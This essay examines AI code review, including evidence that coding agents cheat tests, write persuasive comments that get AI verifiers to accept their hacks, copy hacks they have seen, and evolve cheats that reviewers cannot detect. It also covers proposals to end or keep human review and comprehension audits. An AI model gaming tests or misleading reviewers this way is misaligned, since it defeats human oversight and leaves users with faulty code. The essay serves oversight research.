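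- A *verifier*, a separate model, accepted or rejected each solution. Verifiers blocked most hacks. When their rejections also went back to the planner and coder as feedback, several verifiers reduced the hacks delivered to zero or nearly zero.

A separate reviewer therefore looks better than self-review, but independence was not the only difference between them. The verifier could reject a solution, while the self-reviewing coder could only be asked to reconsider. Even the strictest verifiers rejected some honest solutions, and sorting those out takes time. All three tricks were well known, so these results are about the best one could expect from AI reviewers checking for cheating.

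Most verifiers accepted more hacks when they could see that a solution had passed the leaky tests. Passing should not reassure a reviewer looking for hacks, because a hack is by definition code that passes. This is the most useful finding for ordinary teams, since many run the AI reviewer after the tests and let it see the result. When verifiers could see the test result, they also accepted hacks by commercial models more often than hacks by models whose weights anyone can download.

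Persuasive comments in the code may be one reason. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues passed solutions along a chain of agents, each of which used the previous agent's work as examples. When the agents were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro working on hard problems, hacks and comments justifying them became more common along the chain, and the justifications became more convincing.

A missed cheat can also lead to more cheating. After being shown ten solutions by a cheating model, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed hack in 85% of its own solutions to other problems, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. Cheats would be far less concentrated in a normal codebase, but agents read existing code to learn how a project does things, so a reviewer who misses one cheat may be giving later agents an example to copy.

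### What people do once an AI has reviewed the code

The best-known experiment on this is Tufano and colleagues' *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 developers reviewed code under three conditions: with no prior review, with a review by ChatGPT, and with an imaginary perfect tool's review, which listed every important issue. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the AI-generated reviews redirected the developers' attention. With ChatGPT's review, developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, saved no time, and were no more confident in the result.

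ChatGPT was a far weaker reviewer in 2024 than Opus 5 is, so the finding about serious issues may be out of date. The finding about attention could have become more important, because as AI reviewers improve, looking only where they point works more often and people get less practice at looking elsewhere. The study does not seem to have been replicated with a current AI reviewer. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues were still asking for controlled studies of *automation bias*, people's tendency to defer to an automated system.

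Related experiments suggest that people don't simply defer to AI. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial that Meta ran in October and November 2024, in which reviewers saw AI-written patches that addressed their own comments. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches. The slowdown disappeared after Meta showed the patches only to the author and collapsed them for the reviewer, leaving reviewers less to check.

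*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they reviewed code labelled as AI-written. Participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in this code and looked for style and consistency problems instead. One test manager admitted that he or she gave such code little attention when short of time. The labels were about who wrote the code, but an AI reviewer's approval could plausibly have the same effect.

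Companies' figures are consistent with a transfer of trust. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is on. Chowdhury and colleagues cite this figure as an example of the industry's optimism. At the company in He's study, AI reviewers grew to cover 84% of pull requests while the share with written human comments roughly halved. Neither figure shows that AI review caused people to read less, because the volume of code was also rising.

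A team might still be better off with an AI reviewer even if it makes people read less closely. Suppose people miss 50% of cheats when they read closely, the AI reviewer misses 30%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 15%. If people relax and miss 90%, the two together miss 27%, which is much worse than 15% but still better than the 50% that people miss alone.

The average understates the loss for a kind of cheat that the AI reviewer never recognises, though. Careful people would catch half of these cheats, while relaxed people would catch a tenth. Training could also make these cheats more common. If an agent is rewarded for getting past an AI reviewer, the cheats that remain after training are the ones the reviewer can't detect. This happened when Baker and colleagues penalised whatever GPT-4o noticed in an agent's reasoning.

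### What would make AI review a real check

A team could rely on an AI reviewer for more than convenience if four things were true:

1. The team knows what share of known cheats the AI reviewer misses.
2. Its errors are unlike those of the agent that wrote the code.
3. People read a random sample of changes, including some that it approved.
4. Its findings reach the people who train the agent.

The benchmarks are a decent start for estimating miss rates, but they mostly measure ordinary bugs, and results on public code don't carry over neatly to private code. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a test set from their own history. To estimate the miss rate for cheats, a team could plant some in pull requests and count how many the AI reviewer flags. If it misses 20 out of 100, the true miss rate for cheats of that kind is probably between 13% and 29%. This takes little effort, but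 it works only for tricks the team already knows. Because a reviewer that rejects everything misses no cheats, the team should also include some pull requests without planted cheats to check for false alarms.

For now, human reviewers' errors still differ most from an AI's, but teams could easily do more to make an AI reviewer's errors differ from the author's. They can make sure the agent that wrote the code isn't its only reviewer. They can withhold the test results and the author's explanation from at least one AI reviewer, much as Sumner hid the first agent's reasoning from the two that checked its work. They can also have the reviewer run the code. On one task, Opus 5 ran a video downloader on archived web pages and found that the change worked on only two of the nine it tried. Other models had missed this.

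Practice falls furthest short on human sampling. Duma and colleagues found that, of the agents' pull requests that received comments, 59% received them only from AI reviewers. People read some changes that an AI reviewer has passed, but they choose them by project, urgency or suspicion, so nobody can use the results to estimate what the AI reviewer misses.

A good AI reviewer also makes this sampling harder. If it first removes 72% of the cheats, a person who would otherwise need to read 460 random changes to notice that an agent cheats needs to read about 1,600 approved changes. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent cheats should therefore sample from all its changes or read the rejected ones, where cheats are concentrated. But only the approved changes can show what the AI reviewer misses, so a team that skips them because they have already been checked won't find those misses.

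When a model's developer runs an AI reviewer on the agents its own staff use, as OpenAI does with its monitor, the findings reach people who can change the model. Elsewhere, the reviewer's comment usually goes to the programmer or straight back to the coding agent, the line gets fixed, and no one tells the model's developer. This wastes an advantage of AI reviewers, which is that they record everything they flag and one product may cover thousands of projects. Its vendor could notice a model repeating a trick that each human reviewer has seen only once, and report it to the model's developer.

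## The case for ending human review and the proposals for keeping it

AI reviewers catch many bugs that people miss, and people read a shrinking share of the code anyway. One option is to stop requiring a person to read most changes. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for this. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, did not run a new study. He combines existing evidence into an argument with three premises:

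1. Coding agents can meet every goal of code review, at lower cost than people.
2. It is an unstable arrangement to have agents write the code and people review all of it.
3. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

His conclusion is narrower than his title. Agents would approve most features, bug fixes and routine updates, while people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

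### Can agents meet the goals of review?

Monperrus takes four goals of code review from Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its codebase is changing. Style is the easiest to handle without human reviewers, since automated tools have checked much of it for years. To pass on knowledge, he proposes that agents write explanations and documentation at merge time, though he concedes that teams would lose some of the informal conversation that review brings. He makes no separate argument about team awareness, which summaries written by agents would maintain only if people read them.

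Monperrus's evidence on defects is too weak to support the premise. Agents went from solving under 2% of the issues in SWE-bench to over 80%, but SWE-bench measures how well they write fixes, not how well they review them. The two studies he relies on for AI review date from 2022 and 2023, before current agents existed. Yang's later benchmark provides better evidence. In it, Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but missed a fifth of those they had caught. That makes it a good second reviewer, but Monperrus's case depends on it being able to replace human reviewers.

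In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus lists how agents compare with human reviewers as an open research question. Until someone builds a suitable benchmark, he writes, claims that either is better "rest on proxy evidence". This seems to conflict with his premise that agents already review code at least as well as humans do.

The list of goals also dates from 2013, when colleagues wrote the code under review. It doesn't include noticing when the author cheats or reporting the cheating to whoever trains the author. AI reviewers might do both, but they could meet all four goals on the list without doing either.

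### Can people keep reviewing everything?

Monperrus thinks mandatory human review fails for two reasons. People approve agents' code because it looks right and passes the tests, so their approval gives no real assurance. And agents' output grows while reviewers' time doesn't, so changes wait in a queue and reviewers start to rush.

He supports the first reason with a 2015 paper about reviewers at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. For the second, he cites *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues. They found that developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote a small web server 55.8% faster. They timed a single task, so their result doesn't show how many more pull requests a developer submits.

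Company records now support his point about volume much better than his own citations do. At the company in He's study, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests with no human review roughly tripled. The evidence for careless approval is mixed, and people who do read the code evidently still add something. Reviewers at that company commented slightly more on changes labelled as AI-written than on others, and METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

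Monperrus is probably right that a rule requiring a person to read every change won't last, but it doesn't follow that people should read only the exceptions. Under his proposal, people step in when an agent is uncertain or a change crosses a risk threshold, and nobody reads a random sample of the rest. A modest random sample can reveal a recurring cheat however much code agents produce. Without one, a cheat that the AI reviewers confidently approve would never reach a person.

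In the longer version of his paper, the person reads only a structured summary of what the agents agreed on. This calls for caution, because agents' write-ups sometimes misled the AI reviewers Greenblatt used. If the reviewing agents accept a false claim, their summary will probably repeat it.

### Does reading still pay?

According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. He argues that the benefit shrinks as agents catch more of the defects, and concludes that it has already fallen below the cost. He doesn't estimate the benefit, though. A simple way to do so is to say that reading a change pays if

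p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the change contains a fault the AI reviewer missed, *q* is the chance that a person would catch it, *L* is the loss if it ships, and *c* is the cost of reading.

Suppose a 100-line change takes half an hour to read, at a cost of €40. If 1% of changes still contain a fault and a reviewer would catch half of these faults, review pays for itself only if the average fault costs more than €8,000. A badly placed button doesn't cost that much, but a flaw in the payment code could. The cost therefore supports Monperrus's case for ending human review of a lot of routine work, and he already exempts the high-risk changes where review is worth the money.

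But this calculation considers only a single team. If a reader notices that a model writes special cases for its tests and reports it, the model's developer can correct the problem for everyone who uses the model. The team that did the reading gets only a small part of the benefit. Each team could therefore sensibly cut back on reading, but together they would remove most of the readers who could report such problems.

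Monperrus addresses several objections. To reduce missed defects, he suggests requiring several agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree before a merge. But in Yang's tests, pooling reviews by different models gained only a few percentage points. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or a variable name, and that nobody has a complete defence. An agent might do something similar to get its own work approved, as Gemini's increasingly persuasive comments in Hu's experiment suggest.

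His most useful proposal is to measure AI reviewers by the share of planted or independently confirmed defects they find and the share that reach users after the reviewers approve the code. Before it drops human review, a company could collect these numbers to test directly whether his first premise holds there.

### Errors that the score doesn't show

Ronald Bodkin, the audit proposal's lead author, took nearly the opposite position on AI research in August 2026. He argued that research teams, especially those working on safety, still need to understand the code their agents write.

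He starts from the difficulty of checking that code does what people meant. A programming contest supplies an automatic checker, so checking an answer takes no judgement. The written specification for an experiment's code leaves out a great deal, such as what to do with missing data or how much rounding error is acceptable, though the code may look similar to a contest answer. Researchers discover many of these requirements only as they work. Some mathematical results are an exception, because a researcher can state them formally and have a computer verify the proof.

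Bodkin argues that repeated testing removes only the errors that show up in whatever the team measures. An error that raises the score looks like progress, so the agent will tend to keep it. Researchers may miss it too, because they look harder for bugs when a result is disappointing than when it is welcome.

His example is a scoring bug in research on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which studies whether a weak model can supply the training labels for a stronger one. Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

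PGR = (accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

Bodkin gives no numbers, so this example of the bug uses invented ones. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%. A team compares two methods on 1,000 questions. The model answers every question under method A but leaves some hard ones blank under method B. The scoring code should count blanks as wrong, but it skips them.

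| | Correct | Blank | True accuracy | True PGR | Reported accuracy | Reported PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 700 | 0 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Method B | 660 | 120 | 66% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| Method B, after more tuning | 620 | 220 | 62% | 10% | 79.5% | 97% |

The team drops method A, which was better, and asks an agent to improve method B. The agent finds changes that make the model skip more hard questions. The reported PGR rises from 75% to 97% while the true PGR falls from 30% to 10%. The automated tests still pass, because they check only that the answers load and that the code produces a score. New held-out questions wouldn't help, since the same code would score them.

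If the bug had made method B look worse than the weak model, someone would probably have opened the scoring code and seen that it divides by the number of questions answered instead of by 1,000.

The best counter-argument is that automated checks are improving quickly and people miss a lot too. In Yang's benchmark, the best model's detection rate rose by about half in five months, while Kemerer and Paulk's careful reviewers missed many defects even in their own programs. A good AI reviewer might well spot the wrong denominator. It could also check the scoring code after every result, good or bad, which busy researchers don't do. Bodkin's point about motivation therefore supports making the same checks whatever the result, whether a person or an AI does them.

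Bodkin puts the burden of proof on those who want to rely on automated checks, since nobody has shown that the checks find such errors reliably. That seems right for safety research, where a scoring bug that makes an unsafe model look safe may go unnoticed until the model is in use. It is less convincing for ordinary software, where users report many faults and the company can fix them, as happened with Bun. Nobody has shown that people who understand the code find these errors reliably either.

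### Learning to code with AI

Even Monperrus's plan needs people who can judge the most dangerous changes, and there may be fewer of them if programmers learn their trade by delegating to AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with a randomised experiment on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Afterwards, they all took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested their understanding of Trio's concepts and their ability to read code that used it and find errors in such code.

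The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the people who worked without AI did better than the average person who had it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

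The gap was widest on finding errors and narrowest on reading code, which is only mildly reassuring for review because reviewers have to do both. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about errors because they ran into more of them, a median of three per person compared with one in the AI group. The comparison between question types is weaker evidence than the overall result, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it.

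Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

Shen and Tamkin used one library, one hour and a quiz taken straight afterwards, so they can't say whether the gap would last. In two early pilots, 25% to 35% of participants used AI against the rules, so Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. They expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people even less to do, but they didn't test this.

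The experiment also did not test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. All of them were learning something new. The experiment is decent evidence that people who let AI write unfamiliar code are worse at checking it soon afterwards. A reviewer who first sees a library in an agent's pull request may be in a similar position.

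### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. The work may consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs, and whoever directed the agents and accepted the results must answer questions about all of it.

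The meeting resembles an oral exam and lasts up to 90 minutes. The team must deeply understand the design, what the code does, and how the work proceeded, and must know the findings and their analysis well. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, which researchers in general can't yet do. Participants may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one team member must be able to answer questions.

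The auditors then give one of three grades:

- **Pass:** the team understands everything important that the auditors asked about.
- **Conditional pass:** there is a gap in a less critical area, and the team must close it by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the team lacks a significant piece of understanding, or shows a general pattern of gaps.

After a failure, the company must pause work on the contribution and hold back the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

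Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, drafted by Claude Fable, that closely resembles the scoring bug. Agents have written most of a program that runs training experiments and automatically promotes the best model. People have reviewed every pull request. The team explains the design well, and its leader says that the program leaves out runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where it does this, but the program actually gives those runs the median score for anything they didn't finish, so a broken run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

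In the other fictional case, an engineer can't explain an odd result, repeats the test and reports the second number. The reasoning is flawed, but when questioned, the engineer understands what was done, so the team passes. An audit can find that people have lost track of their code, but a pass doesn't mean the code or the conclusion is right.

### Cost, rehearsed answers and competitive pressure

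No company has piloted comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real-world experience, and say that their grading standards are immature.

They estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months. It would use about 1,000 auditor hours, or around 45 per audit, and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting setup. In 1,000 hours, someone reading 200 lines an hour could cover 200,000 lines, a fifth of Sumner's port. A large AI company could easily afford the pilot, but few people can question its researchers as equals.

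A team might prepare answers as soon as it hears about an audit. To counter this, the proposal has auditors give short notice, ask unplanned follow-up questions, and look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. A team that studies its code the night before may find a bug, but its preparation would also lead the auditors to overestimate how well people understand the work they weren't asked about. The audit is supposed to be blameless, which should make people more honest, but blamelessness will be hard to maintain if one person's wrong answer holds up a major release.

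Competitive pressure is the most serious obstacle. A company that pauses after a failed audit may fall behind rivals that don't hold audits, and auditors who depend on the company for access or income have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues think a legal requirement would protect the audits best. Their proposed pilot could show what audits cost and whether auditors agree on grades. Because it wouldn't bind the company to pause anything, it couldn't show whether a company would accept a failure that delayed a product.

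### Cheaper ways to keep people reading

A project can accept fewer changes. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, compares review to a queue. If 40 pull requests arrive each day and people can review 30, the backlog grows by ten a day and passes 2,500 within nine months. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. A project with such a backlog has to slow the arrival of pull requests or turn some away. Pi, an open-source coding agent, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

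This is the only low-effort measure that raises the share of code people can read without requiring them to read more. It suits volunteer projects, which have no obligation to merge anyone's code, better than companies that have told their engineers to double their output. However, an agent may cheat just as often for a trusted contributor as for a stranger. Ronacher expects machines to review code before people do and thinks people will stay accountable for it, but he admits that he doesn't know how this will work.

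Teams can also ask for smaller pull requests. Human reviewers settled on small changes long before agents wrote code, and a reader is more likely to understand 60 lines than 600. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and it can hide faults such as the missing connections in SpecBench's databases.

Routing by risk means people read the dangerous changes and agents approve the others. Monperrus recommends it, and some of the programmers in Agarwal's sample thought it would speed up their teams. Its weak point is deciding which changes are dangerous. Almost any filter would have classed the line that limited Bun's list to 64 entries as harmless. If an agent assigns the risk level, it can make its own work look routine. A team should at least set the rules by file or by function, outside the agent's control, and read a random sample of the changes classed as safe.

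Reading the code that evaluates other code is probably the most promising use of reviewers' limited time. A 50-line scoring function takes 15 minutes to read carefully, and an error in it can distort every experiment that uses it. The same goes for specifications, tests, and the code that rewards a model during training. Flaws in OpenAI's training tasks let the `exit(0)` trick spread. Yet most of Rahman's respondents would probably accept new AI-written tests without further explanation once the automated checks had passed.

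Reading the tests doesn't show what an agent did to pass them, so people also need to read some ordinary changes. Suppose the ten reviewers, who together can read 4,000 lines a day, spend 2,500 on tests, specifications and training code. That leaves 1,500 lines, enough for 15 random changes of 100 lines each. Reading 460 changes, the sample size calculated earlier for a 1% cheating rate, would then take them about 31 working days, compared with 12 if they read nothing else.
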